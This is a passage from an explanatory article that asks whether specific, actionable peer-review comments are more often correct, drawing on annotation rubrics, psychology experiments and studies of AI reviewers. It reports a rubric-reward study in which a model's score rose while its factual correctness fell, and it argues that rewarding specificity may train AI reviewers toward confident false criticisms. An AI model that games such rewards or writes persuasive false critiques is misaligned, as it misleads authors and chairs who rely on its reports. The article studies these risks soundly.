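# Are specific, actionable review comments more often correct and useful?

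## What makes a review comment specific, actionable, correct or useful

In peer review, journals and conferences ask researchers to judge a paper before publishing it. A reviewer's report consists largely of review comments, which are separate criticisms or requests, such as a doubt about a statistical test or a call for one more experiment. The authors use these comments to revise the paper. At a conference, an area chair weighs the reviews, recommends acceptance or rejection, and often writes a meta-review, a short summary of the reasons.

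Guidelines commonly ask reviewers for specific and actionable comments. *The Good, the Bad and the Constructive* (Sadallah, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) cites several conferences that tell reviewers to be specific and to give authors ideas for improvement, and *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (2026) includes actionability among its criteria for a good review. Developers now train AI reviewers, language models that write reviews, to make such comments too. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes Remor, a model whose training reward counts actionable suggestions among other qualities. In *ActReview*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pair each criticism with a plan for fixing the problem. AAAI, an AI conference, has already run an AI reviewer on all 22,977 main-track submissions for its 2026 meeting (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits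 and opportunities of AI reviewers*).

If a conference or a developer rewards a reviewer for specific and actionable comments, does the reviewer also become right more often, or only look more diligent?

### Specificity, grounding, actionability and verifiability

Specificity is how precisely a comment states what is wrong with the paper. A remark that would fit many papers is not specific. Grounding is how clearly a comment identifies the part of the paper it is about. Actionability is how clearly it explains what the authors should do, and verifiability is how well it supports its claim with reasons, common knowledge or references.

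Sadallah and colleagues turned these properties into 1-to-5 scales for RevUtil, a dataset of 1,430 review comments scored by human annotators. Grounding and specificity share one scale, and another, helpfulness, records an overall judgement. The examples below come from the scale definitions, and some are shortened.

| Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 2: "It is not clear if this trend holds across different model architectures." | 5: "What will happen if you use the evaluation metric X instead of Y?" |
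| Grounding and specificity | 1: the topic is a hot one, but the analysis is poor | 5: the differences in Table 2 are so small that nobody can tell which of the proposed methods work |
| Verifiability | 1: on many datasets the improvement is marginal (no reason or figure given) | 5: the result is surprising because it assumes almost nothing about the network's architecture, and such results usually need strong assumptions |
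| Helpfulness | 1: the transfer tasks are too artificial | 5: the abstract needs to be a compact summary, with less detail on the algorithm |

Annotators rate actionability by whether the reviewer states the action or leaves the authors to infer it, and whether the authors would know how to carry it out. Concreteness matters more than explicitness, so a comment hinting that the authors left out two well-known baselines gets a 4 even though it never asks for them, while an explicit but vague request gets a 3. A comment that only says an idea is not new gets a 1.

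The shared scale gives more weight to grounding (whether a comment identifies the part of the paper it addresses) than to specificity (how precisely it describes the problem). A comment that says only that one method "seems out of place" in Figure 7 gets a 4, while one that explains exactly what is missing from the captions of "some figures" gets a 3. Other rubrics define these qualities differently, so two studies that both report "actionability" may not have measured the same thing. *RbtAct* (2026), for example, has separate criteria for specificity and groundedness, and gives its top actionability score only to a short plan with steps, locations in the paper, and parameters or tests.

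Annotators rate helpfulness subjectively as an overall score, but it is defined as a combination of the other three scales. If helpfulness rises with specificity, part of that correlation follows from the definition.

The annotators do not judge whether a comment is true on any of the four scales. They could hardly have done so, since they read the comments without the papers. Verifiability comes closest, but a supported claim can still be false. One of that scale's examples of a 4 is a complaint that a statistical analysis looks incorrect because its p-values do not fit the usual thresholds for significance. If the reviewer means only that the p-values are too high, this is a bad reason, because a high p-value is not a sign that the authors ran the test wrongly.

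Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) note the same gap in *ReviewScore*, where they compare methods of scoring reviews and credit RevUtil with covering groundedness but not factual correctness. The gap matters less for RevUtil's original purpose, because Sadallah and colleagues mainly wanted to help reviewers write comments that authors can use. Researchers, including RevUtil co-author Iryna Gurevych, have since applied the scales to AI systems. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* (2026) uses the actionability scale as criteria for a reward model, which scores texts so that developers can train other models on the scores. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) follow the RevUtil framework in *ProReviewer* to rank AI reviewers.

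### Correctness, significance and usefulness

A comment is correct if the paper really has the fault it alleges. Kim and colleagues had scientists from the matching subfield judge each comment as correct or not. Their definition requires the comment's main point to be both correct and clearly stated. A muddled comment about a real fault can therefore be marked incorrect, so the definition itself slightly ties correctness to clear wording.

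Ryu and colleagues use a stricter test. They call a criticism misinformed if it is incorrect or rests on any incorrect premise about the paper, and a question misinformed if the paper already answers it. A detailed comment with a sound main point and one mistaken aside could pass Kim and colleagues' test but fail this one. In reviews of 40 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR, their annotators judged 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions misinformed.

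Significance is how much a fault, if real, matters to the paper. Kim and colleagues distinguish concerns whose repair would meaningfully improve the paper, marginal ones such as typos, and items that the reviewer should have left out. Their experts rate significance only for correct comments, and evidence only for comments that are correct and at least marginally significant. RevUtil's annotators score verifiability without first judging whether the comment is true. A false criticism with good-looking references can therefore score well on verifiability in RevUtil, whereas Kim and colleagues' experts would not rate the evidence for a comment they had judged incorrect.

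A comment is useful if it helps the authors improve the paper or helps a chair decide whether to accept it. A comment that identifies a fatal design flaw may settle the chair's decision without helping the authors, who can't fix the flaw before the deadline. Sadallah and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers address some comments to the chair, and that their own scales may not suit these comments. A correct comment can also be of little use if it only concerns something minor, such as a comma. Even a false criticism is sometimes useful, because it shows the authors that a passage misleads careful readers.

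### One paper and four comments

Imagine a paper on a reading app for eight-year-olds. The authors drew lots among twelve schools. In six of them, 300 pupils used the app for twenty minutes a day on top of their normal lessons; in the other six, 300 pupils had normal lessons only. The app pupils did better on a comprehension test at the end of the year, and the authors conclude that the app's adaptive software improves comprehension. Table 2 gives the result, with standard errors that treat all 600 pupils as independent of each other. According to a note under the table, the analysis adjusts for each pupil's score at the start of the year. An appendix contains the lesson plans, the test and the code. A reviewer writes four comments:

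- Specific and correct: "The standard errors in Table 2 treat pupils as independent, but you assigned the app by school. Please recompute them with clustering by school."
- Specific and false: "Table 2 ignores differences in reading ability at the start of the year. Please add the starting score to the model and rerun it."
- General and correct: "The conclusion goes further than the design allows."
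- General and false: "The paper lacks the detail that others would need to repeat the study."

Addressing the comment on standard errors would take the authors an afternoon and may overturn their result, because twelve schools provide much less evidence than 600 pupils. The area chair can confirm the comment from the table and the description of the design.

The comment on starting scores is just as easy to check, which is an advantage of specific comments, and the authors can answer it in one line by pointing to the note. But a busy chair who doesn't check may well count the comment against the paper, because the reviewer has named a table, a familiar problem and a standard remedy. Authors who are afraid to contradict a reviewer may also spend a day on an analysis they have already done.

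The comment on the conclusion concerns the most serious fault. The pupils who used the app read for twenty minutes more every day than the others, so the extra reading alone could explain their scores. Because the reviewer doesn't say this, the authors have to guess what is wrong and may respond by softening a sentence. The chair has little basis for a rejection and may discount the comment. Mentioning the twenty minutes would have made the comment specific but hardly more actionable, since only a new trial would remove the fault.

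The authors can refute the charge of missing detail only by listing what the appendix contains, which takes far longer than making the charge. The chair will probably give the charge little weight but cannot safely dismiss it without checking the appendix.

An annotator who saw only these comments, as RevUtil's annotators would have, would probably score both comments on Table 2 high and the other two low. The scores would not distinguish the true comment from the false one in either pair.

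### Precision, recall and rubric rewards

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are valid, and recall is the share of the known faults that the reviewer raises. Two of the four comments on the app paper are valid, so precision is 50%. If the paper has five known faults, recall is 40%. If the reviewer drops the two general comments under pressure to be specific, precision stays at 50%, because one of the remaining two is valid. But recall falls to 20%, because the reviewer no longer raises the fault that undermines the paper's conclusion.

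Except for invented examples, nobody has a complete list of a paper's faults. Researchers often use human reviewers' comments instead, but that list is short. *CoCoReviewBench* (Deng, Ke et al., 2026) sorted the review comments on 3,900 papers into 23 subcategories of things a review can cover. On average, a single reviewer covered 5.1 subcategories, and all of a paper's reviewers together covered 9.2. An AI reviewer's comment that matches no human comment may therefore still be correct, since it could concern a fault that the humans missed or left out.

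A rubric reward is a training signal that developers compute by scoring a model's text against written criteria. They use it where no answer key exists. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats training on tasks with a checkable answer as the special case in which a single criterion, a match with the known answer, decides everything. For open-ended texts the developers write several criteria with weights, and a second language model, the verifier, decides for each criterion whether the text meets it. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, the reward with all weights positive is

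$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier judges that the text meets it and 0 if not. Training then makes high-scoring texts more likely.

An invented rubric for review comments gives weight 2 to naming a table, figure or section, weight 2 to saying exactly what is wrong there, and weight 1 to proposing a repair. The true comment on standard errors and the false one on starting scores, both about Table 2, get the full reward of 1, while the true comment on the conclusion gets 0. If the rubric also gives weight 5 to the fault really being in the paper, the comment on standard errors still gets 1, but the other two tie at 0.5. Applying the added criterion requires a verifier that can tell which faults are real.

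Existing rewards differ in how directly they check whether a criticism is true. Fang and colleagues reward the content of a review by averaging a judge model's scores for technical depth and grounding, and no term in their reward directly scores whether a criticism is true. Ma and colleagues had a language model write a separate rubric for each criticism of each paper, partly from reference comments, so the verifier can compare a diagnosis with the rubric.

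### Three comparisons

"Specific comments are more often correct" can mean that one reviewer's specific comments are correct more often than their general ones, that reviewers or systems that write more specifically are correct more often, or that a reviewer will be correct more often once rewarded for specificity. The practical question is whether the third claim is true, and evidence for the first two does not establish it.

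Two invented reviewers, each with twenty comments, show why.

| Reviewer | Specific comments | True among these | General comments | True among these | True in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 16 of 20 |
| Ben | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 9 of 20 |

Both reviewers' specific comments are true more often than their general ones (90% against 70% for Anna, 50% against 25% for Ben). But Ben is the more specific reviewer, and only 45% of all his comments are true, compared with 80% of Anna's. A chair who chose reviewers by their specificity would choose Ben. If the conference rewarded specificity, Anna might add a table number and a request to each of her ten general comments. All twenty of her comments would then be specific, but at most sixteen would be true, as before.

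Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviewers on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers backed their claims with quotations from the paper, its code or outside sources. They made more incorrect comments than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but their correct comments were more often significant and well evidenced. This result compares reviewers with each other, so it doesn't show whether the better-grounded comments of any one AI reviewer were the correct ones.

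Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model before and after training on rubric rewards, though it answered questions in medicine and science rather than writing reviews. Language-model judges that applied the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's. Training mostly improved completeness, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. These declines are estimates that no expert panel confirmed, and training on a rubric for reviewing might have different effects. Still, the model's rubric score rose while its judged correctness fell, which a comparison of finished answers from different models could not have shown.

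## Theoretical reasons to expect specific comments to be right or wrong

Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people choose how precisely to answer a factual question and researchers compare the answer with the truth.

### Confidence and precision

Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011), in *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, showed 40 people a list of 40 facts, each with a four-digit answer that did not end in zero. The participants then answered 20 questions about these facts from memory and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers measured precision by counting the zeros at the end of an answer, so 4,800 counted as less precise than 4,812.

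Within each participant's answers, precision correlated with confidence at 0.42 on average and with accuracy at 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The correlation with accuracy is weak, but it was positive for 29 of the 40 participants and stayed mostly positive when the researchers controlled for stated confidence.

People can also deliberately adjust how precise they are. *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer, 2002) describes how people who want to report a memory accurately either withhold what they feel unsure about or give a less precise answer that is unlikely to be wrong.

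Reviewers may do the same. A reviewer who has worked through Table 2 of the reading-app paper might write that the standard errors ignore the assignment by school, while one who only suspects a problem might write that the statistics need attention. If so, each reviewer's specific comments will be right more often than that reviewer's general ones.

However, the link may not hold between reviewers. Seven participants in the memory experiment gave every answer to the last digit. Their average error was 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for the others, and they were slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues think these people typed meaningless final digits when they were unsure. Seven people are too few to prove that precise people are less accurate, but if someone is always precise, their precision doesn't help us tell which of their answers are more accurate.

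### The trade-off between accuracy and informativeness

That experiment measured accuracy as closeness to the truth, so 4,812 is a good answer if the truth is 4,809. Closeness is the wrong measure for most review comments, because the fault a comment alleges is either in the paper or not. An experiment in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) is a better comparison, because it also recorded whether each answer was true as stated.

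They asked 44 students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight. For each question, the students chose a scale, such as centuries, decades or single years, and marked one interval on it. Errors were smaller when the intervals were narrower, which agrees with the memory experiment. But the narrower intervals did not contain the correct answer much more often than the wider ones. The table leaves out the coarsest scale because its single interval always contained the correct answer.

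| Scale, from coarse to fine | Contained the truth when students chose this scale | Would have contained the truth if students had used this scale for every question |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 51% | 67% |
| Third | 37% | 43% |
| Fourth | 46% | 24% |
| Fifth | 55% | 13% |
| Sixth | 56% | 5% |

The students used fine scales when they knew the answer well and coarse ones otherwise. Their fine-scale answers were accurate only because they could give coarse answers to the other questions. If they had answered every question on the finest scale, they would have been right 5% of the time.

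Requiring every comment to be specific takes the same freedom away from reviewers. The comparison is imperfect, because the students could not look anything up, whereas a reviewer can go back to the paper. If the requirement makes reviewers reread the methods section before they criticize it, their comments may become more specific and more often right. The main question the theory leaves open is whether a demand for detail leads to more reading or more guessing.

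There is a reason to fear guessing. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), people ranked estimates by preference, and their rankings fitted a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. One question was how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents learned that the right answer was 159 and chose between the estimates "140–150" and "50–300". Although only the wide estimate contained the truth, 90% preferred the narrow one. The model measures inaccuracy as

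$$\frac{|t-m|}{g}$$

where $t$ is the truth, $m$ the middle of the interval and $g$ its width. The narrow estimate scores 1.4 and the wide one about 0.06, so the wide estimate is far more accurate by this measure. Respondents accepted the error because "50–300" told them almost nothing.

Speakers seem to know that listeners feel this way. In the 1997 paper, Yaniv and Foster point out that speakers get credit for being informative immediately, but get credit for being accurate only once someone learns the truth. When they asked another group for intervals they were 95% sure of, only 43% contained the answer. In a forum post he co-wrote, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern defends such guesses as a sensible balance between being right and being informative, rather than as overconfidence. On either interpretation, the narrow intervals were wrong more often than the stated certainty allowed.

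The conflict is worst for people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that they often gave more precise answers than their confidence justified, and that a "don't know" option could relieve the pressure to do so. A reviewer who has half understood a paper is in a similar position when the review form requires a list of weaknesses.

### Each added detail is another chance to be wrong

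Probability theory gives a more general argument against detail. The conjunction rule says that two things together are never more probable than either of them alone:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(B)$$

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people easily break this rule. They described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had demonstrated against nuclear power. A large majority of respondents judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" to be more probable than "bank teller".

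The rule applies to review comments too. "The conclusion goes further than the design allows" is a general criticism of the app paper. Adding "because the app pupils read for twenty minutes more each day" makes the criticism specific, but it also adds a claim that could be wrong. Both versions happen to be true, but before anyone checks, the longer one cannot be more probable than the shorter one. If a comment rests on five independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is about 77%.

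How much this lowers measured correctness depends on the definition used, because an incorrect side remark counts against a comment under Ryu and colleagues' definition but may not under Kim and colleagues'.

The conjunction argument compares two claims only when one implies the other, so it can't show whether a specific comment on Table 2 is more likely to be right than a general remark about the literature review. Naming a location can also make a claim safer. "Experiment 3 has no control group" is more specific than "none of the experiments has a control group", but it is at least as probable because it follows from the broader claim. Tying a comment to a specific part of the paper may therefore reduce its risk of error, although adding a reason or remedy gives it more ways to be wrong.

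The rule also applies only while the reviewer's knowledge stays the same. A reviewer who checks the appendix for a detail may then make a claim that is far more likely to be true than any they could have made before. The argument is strongest when someone adds detail to a comment without learning more about the paper.

### Detail persuades, whether or not it is true

Extra detail can make a claim more believable while making it less probable. Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 participants in a forecasting congress in 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

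The invasion supplied a plausible cause, and a reviewer's explanation of a fault may work the same way. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, an attorney who fills in guesses about a motive may strengthen the case, although each guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

Even irrelevant detail can make a speaker more persuasive. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes an experiment he ran with Loftus (1989), in which college students read a summary of a criminal case with two conflicting eyewitnesses. In one version, the defence witness said the culprit had dropped "a few store items". In the other, she said "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness admitted she could not remember the items, 47% of the students who had read the vague version found the defendant guilty, but only 6% of those who had read the detailed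 one did. The students also judged that the detailed witness had a better memory for the culprit's face.

An area chair might be wrong to infer, in the same way, that a reviewer who can cite Table 2 has probably understood the design. Bell cites a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe in which people who identified the culprit correctly had worse memories for peripheral details.

The courtroom effect does not always appear. It disappeared when nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, and four later studies by Bell and Jones found no significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty. People can also learn to be less swayed by detail. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 65% of respondents gave a higher estimate for the number of men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for the number who had had a heart attack. When respondents first had to estimate how many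 men were over 55, the error rate fell to 31%. A chair who judged each part of a comment separately might also be less swayed by detail.

### Detail as a sign of careful reading

A chair still has a reason to trust detail if it takes work to produce. A reviewer can write "the evaluation is limited" after reading only the abstract, but has to find the right table before criticising its standard errors. Economists call this kind of detail a costly signal. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), a paper on how readers judge the senders of AI-written messages, summarises signalling theory's central prediction that a signal becomes more credible as sending it requires more time, effort or reputational risk.

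Suppose that careful reviewers write 60% of all comments and skimmers write the other 40%. Careful reviewers are right 90% of the time and write specifically 80% of the time. Skimmers are right 50% of the time and write specifically 20% of the time. Within each group, specific comments are no more often right than general ones. The probability that a specific comment is right is then

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.472}{0.56} \approx 0.84$$

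and for a general comment it is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.268}{0.44} \approx 0.61$$

In this example, specific comments are more often correct because careful reviewers write 86% of them but only 27% of general ones, not because the detail itself makes them more correct.

Now suppose that all reviewers write specific comments, because adding detail no longer takes effort or because the conference rewards it. A specific comment is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, the same as the share of all comments that were right before. The chair can no longer use specificity to tell careful reviewers from skimmers. If the chair still assumes that 84% of specific comments are right, false criticisms will get more weight than they deserve.

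The share of correct comments could also be higher or lower than 0.74. If the skimmers have to guess at the details they add, and wrong details make one in five of the formerly general comments wrong when they would have been right, the share falls to about 0.71. If having to give details instead makes half of the skimmers read carefully, it rises to 0.82.

A language model can name a table, quote a sentence and propose an experiment within seconds, and a false criticism takes it no more effort than a true one. A human reviewer can also have the model make a vague complaint sound specific. When an AI reviewer writes all the comments, detail no longer distinguishes careful reviewers from those who skimmed the paper. Specificity could still indicate confidence if the model has learned the human habit of being vague when unsure, but rewarding it for always being specific would train that habit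 away.

Something similar has already happened to job applications. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an AI cover-letter tool that a large online labour platform gave to some of its workers. The tool made letters more tailored, meaning their text matched the job post more closely. Tailoring is close to specificity, since a tailored letter would not fit many other jobs. After the platform introduced the tool, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to workers' job histories instead.

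Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, built a model of the hiring market from data on the freelance platform Freelancer.com and simulated what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often than in the market before language models. This suggests that losing a signal of ability can make hiring worse even if nobody's ability changes.

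Chairs may or may not adjust as the employers did. Cui and colleagues found an immediate decline, larger among experienced employers. But *Blissful (A)Ignorance* reports that people still form overly positive impressions from written messages, even though many people now write with AI. A chair who handles papers once a year also has less chance to learn than an employer who hires every week.

### Specific claims are easier to check

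One reason to want specific comments, even from a reviewer who made no effort, is that they are easier to check. The comparison with cover letters leaves this out, because a cover letter serves mainly as evidence about its author, whereas a review comment is a claim about a paper that other people can read. Of the two false comments on the app paper, the specific one was far easier to refute.

Tversky and Kahneman write that in science "a hypothesis must risk refutation to be valuable". They define the expected value of a message as its information value if true, multiplied by the probability that it is true. A more specific message can therefore be worth more even though it is less likely to be right.

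Checking can raise the share of correct comments much more when the comments are specific. Suppose 74 of 100 comments are right and 26 are false. If all of them are specific and a checker catches 80% of the false ones, about five false comments remain, and the share that is right rises from 74% to 93%. If all of them are general and the checker catches only 20% of the false ones, about 21 remain, and the share rises only to 78%. Reviewers who expect a check may also recheck the paper before claiming it has a flaw.

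So the argument holds when somebody checks the comment and the result affects the decision. Authors are well placed to check, because they know the paper and want to defend it. It helps if they can reply and the chair reads the reply. A developer can also have a second model compare each comment with the paper before a person sees the comment, if that model can recognise a false criticism.

The argument fails when nobody has time to check the comments. A chair with ten papers, three reviews of each and ten comments in each review has 300 comments to check, which takes ten hours at two minutes per comment. AI reviewers can add many more. The argument also fails when the paper doesn't contain the information needed to check a comment. "The method will break down on recordings with traffic noise" is a specific claim, but testing it takes an experiment. In such cases, a false comment is still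 persuasive because it is detailed, and nobody exposes the error.

### What each argument would lead us to expect

| Argument | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| People are more precise when they are confident | Specific comments are correct more often than general ones by the same reviewer, and the gap narrows when specificity is compulsory |
| Detail shows careful reading | Reviewers who write more specifically are correct more often, but less reliably so once language models write or edit the comments |
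| Each added detail is a risk | Comments become less correct when somebody expands them without rereading the paper, especially if one false premise counts as an error |
| Speakers give up accuracy to be informative | Pressure to be specific produces more false claims, most of all from reviewers who know little about the topic |
| Detail persuades | Readers rate a comment higher after somebody adds details that have no bearing on whether it is true |
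| Specific claims are easier to check | Experts agree more often about whether specific comments are correct, and fewer false ones survive where authors can reply and chairs check |

Some results would fit several of these arguments. If experts find that specific comments from many reviewers are correct more often, the reason could be confidence or careful reading, and only comparing comments by the same reviewer would separate the two. High ratings for specific comments are even harder to interpret. Readers may have noticed that the comments are right or just been impressed by the detail, so researchers also need to know whether the readers checked the paper.

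## Ratings by authors and other readers

Authors know what they did in a paper, so they are more likely than a busy area chair to notice when a criticism is false. Several research groups have asked authors, or other researchers with the paper at hand, to rate the comments on it. Most asked mainly whether the comments were helpful, but one early study measured the specificity and accuracy of each comment.

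### Specificity and accuracy in the MARG study

D'Arcy, Hope and colleagues (2024), in *MARG*, tested three AI reviewers built on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that newer models have since surpassed. Nine researchers in natural language processing and human-computer interaction each uploaded a paper and received a review from each system, without knowing which system wrote which review. The team asked the raters whether they had written the paper they uploaded, so some may not have been authors.

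The simplest system, SARG-B, gave GPT-4 the paper in chunks with a short instruction to write review comments. LiZCa, a method by Liang and colleagues, used a more structured prompt but cut off the end of long papers. MARG-S split the paper among several copies of GPT-4 that sent each other messages, with separate groups for experiments, clarity and impact. Further copies then rewrote each comment to be clear and specific, or deleted it if it asked for something the authors had already done. None of the systems could see the figures, and many equations were garbled in the text they received.

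Together the systems wrote about 37 comments per paper. The participants rated each comment's specificity on four levels, its accuracy on three (accurate, minor inaccuracy, major inaccuracy) and its overall value as good, neutral or bad. Accuracy was close to what the previous sections called correctness. For example, a request for significance tests counted as accurate if the paper lacked them and might benefit from them, even if their importance was doubtful. If the paper already had extensive tests, the request counted as a major inaccuracy.

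D'Arcy and colleagues then grouped the comments into specific and generic ones and estimated how specificity was related to accuracy, holding the system constant and allowing for differences between papers. The coefficient was 1.06 for full accuracy and −0.82 for a major inaccuracy, and both results were statistically significant. These are changes in log-odds, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Exponentiating them gives the odds ratios:

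$$e^{1.06} \approx 2.9 \qquad e^{-0.82} \approx 0.44$$

The odds that a comment was fully accurate were almost three times as high for specific comments as for generic ones, and the odds of a major inaccuracy were less than half as high. Minor inaccuracies were about equally common in both groups.

Odds ratios can make an effect seem larger than the underlying probabilities do. The study's coefficients imply the following rates for SARG-B's comments on a typical paper.

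| Rating | Generic comments | Specific comments |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 15% | 34% |
| Major inaccuracy | 58% | 38% |

Specific comments were more than twice as likely to be accurate as other comments, but about two in three still contained some error. These error rates come from a 2023 model, so they are weak evidence about current reviewers. The link between specificity and accuracy might still hold for newer models, but this study alone can't show that.

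The overall ratings depended on both properties. Participants rated 97% of the comments with a major inaccuracy as bad, compared with 30% of those with a minor one and 23% of the accurate ones. This is partly because the instructions described a bad comment as "useless or invalid". Participants rated none of the comments with a major inaccuracy as good, however detailed they were. Readers who know the paper seem much harder to persuade with false detail than the students who read about the Milk Duds.

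Among accurate comments, participants rated 57% of the specific ones as good but only 19% of the generic ones. This is better evidence that specific comments are more useful when accurate than that they are more often accurate. Even when comments were fully accurate and very specific, participants rated only 59% of them as good. One likely reason is that the definition of accuracy left out significance, so a correct, specific request for an unimportant test could score well on both scales. Some comments also mention details of the paper without using them. In another part of the study, for example, MARG-S listed six methods that the authors had compared with their own, then asked for comparisons with "other state-of-the-art methods" without naming any.

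### More specific systems were not clearly more accurate

The odds ratios compare specific and generic comments by the same system. When D'Arcy and colleagues compared whole systems, the link between specificity and accuracy was much less clear. Participants rated 71% of MARG-S's comments as specific or very specific, against 40% of LiZCa's. MARG-S also had the highest share of fully accurate comments, but by a small margin, and the differences in accuracy between the systems were not significant.

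This comparison is consistent with either a modest benefit from specificity or none. If specific comments are accurate 34% of the time and generic ones 15%, as in the table, raising the specific share from 40% to 71% would raise the share of accurate comments only from about 23% to 29%. LiZCa wrote roughly four comments per paper, and nine papers are far too few to detect a gap of six percentage points.

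The extra detail may have brought small mistakes with it. At the same level of specificity, the odds of a minor inaccuracy were about 1.8 times as high for MARG-S's comments as for SARG-B's. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06), but we would expect it if each added detail is another opportunity for error.

MARG-S produced 3.7 comments per paper that participants rated good, compared with 1.7 for SARG-B and 0.3 for LiZCa. It also produced 8.1 bad ones per paper, and six of the nine participants found its reviews far too long. D'Arcy and colleagues argue that a bad comment does little harm because a person can easily spot and ignore it. That is reasonable for an author working on a draft, but less convincing for an area chair, who would have to check claims about somebody else's paper.

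### Why accurate comments might also be the specific ones

D'Arcy and colleagues did not expect the link between specificity and accuracy, and they offer three possible explanations.

- **Calibration:** GPT-4 may have learned from human writing to be more precise when it is more confident. They cite the memory experiment by Welsh and colleagues.
- **Mode switching:** GPT-4 may tend to produce comments that are good in both respects or bad in both. They connect this to a rumour that the model routes text through different specialised parts, which OpenAI had not confirmed.
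- **Human bias:** people may see a comment as more specific because it is accurate. "There is only one baseline" would fit many papers, but if the paper really has only one, the remark seems to show that the reviewer understood it.

If calibration is the reason, the link should be weaker for MARG-S, which was instructed to make its comments specific, but D'Arcy and colleagues report only a single estimate for all three systems. Mode switching is harder to test from outside the model, and it may have a simpler cause. GPT-4 received some parts of a paper in readable form and others garbled, and it may have written precise, accurate comments about the readable parts and vague, mistaken ones about the rest.

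Human bias would be the most damaging explanation, because the correlation would then partly reflect how raters form judgments rather than the comments themselves. The bias could also run in the other direction, with detail making a comment seem accurate. Each participant entered a comment's specificity, accuracy and overall ratings on the same screen, so one impression could easily influence all three. Two groups of raters could separate the effects, with one rating specificity without seeing the paper, as the RevUtil annotators did, and the other checking accuracy. D'Arcy and colleagues did test whether compliments in the comments had swayed the overall ratings and found no sign of it.

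### Helpful reviews with factual errors

Later surveys of AI reviewers are much larger, but they often ask about a whole review instead of each comment, and one useful comment may be enough to make a whole review seem helpful. *MARG*'s raters found few good comments in LiZCa's reviews. Yet when LiZCa's developers surveyed 308 researchers, 57.4% called GPT-4's feedback helpful or very helpful, according to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026). The two results need not conflict, because the raters and papers differed.

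Google's Paper Assistant Tool shows how much helpfulness and correctness can differ. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) describe offering the tool to authors before the submission deadlines of the theoretical computer science conference STOC and the machine-learning conference ICML. The tool divides a paper into segments and searches them for errors, spending more computation on the difficult ones. In the survey, "grounded" meant factual, not tied to a location in the paper.

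| Authors' answer | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Feedback was mostly or all grounded | 55.8% | 64.8% |

If the same people answered both questions, at least 37% of the STOC respondents and 26% of the ICML respondents found the feedback helpful but did not find it mostly factual. This can happen because one valuable discovery can make up for many false alarms. One author wrote that the tool had found "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months". Authors also reported that it sometimes declared a correct proof wrong. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions, but there were only 857 responses, so enthusiastic authors may be overrepresented.

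The design of *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is closer to *MARG*'s. Thirteen authors, mostly PhD students, rated individual AI comments on their own papers for validity, specificity and helpfulness, and said what they would do in response. A small model that Mun and colleagues had trained to give constructive feedback did better on all four measures than it had before training, but Google's larger Gemini 3 Flash still did better.

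This before-and-after comparison is useful to developers designing rewards because it shows that training can raise specificity and perceived validity together. The training used reviewers' comments that authors had accepted and acted on, and it taught the model to prefer good comments over versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse in specificity, clarity, accuracy, prioritisation or tone. Because accuracy was one of the training goals, the gain in perceived validity may have come from training for accuracy rather than specificity.

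### The AAAI-26 survey

The largest survey accompanied the AI reviews at AAAI's 2026 conference. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) collected 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee reviewers. In each response, the respondent rated statements about one AI or human review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The AI reviewer used GPT-5 in several stages, one of which checked the draft review for unsupported claims.

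Several statements were about detail or concrete suggestions, though none was directly about specificity. The table lists these beside the statements on correctness.

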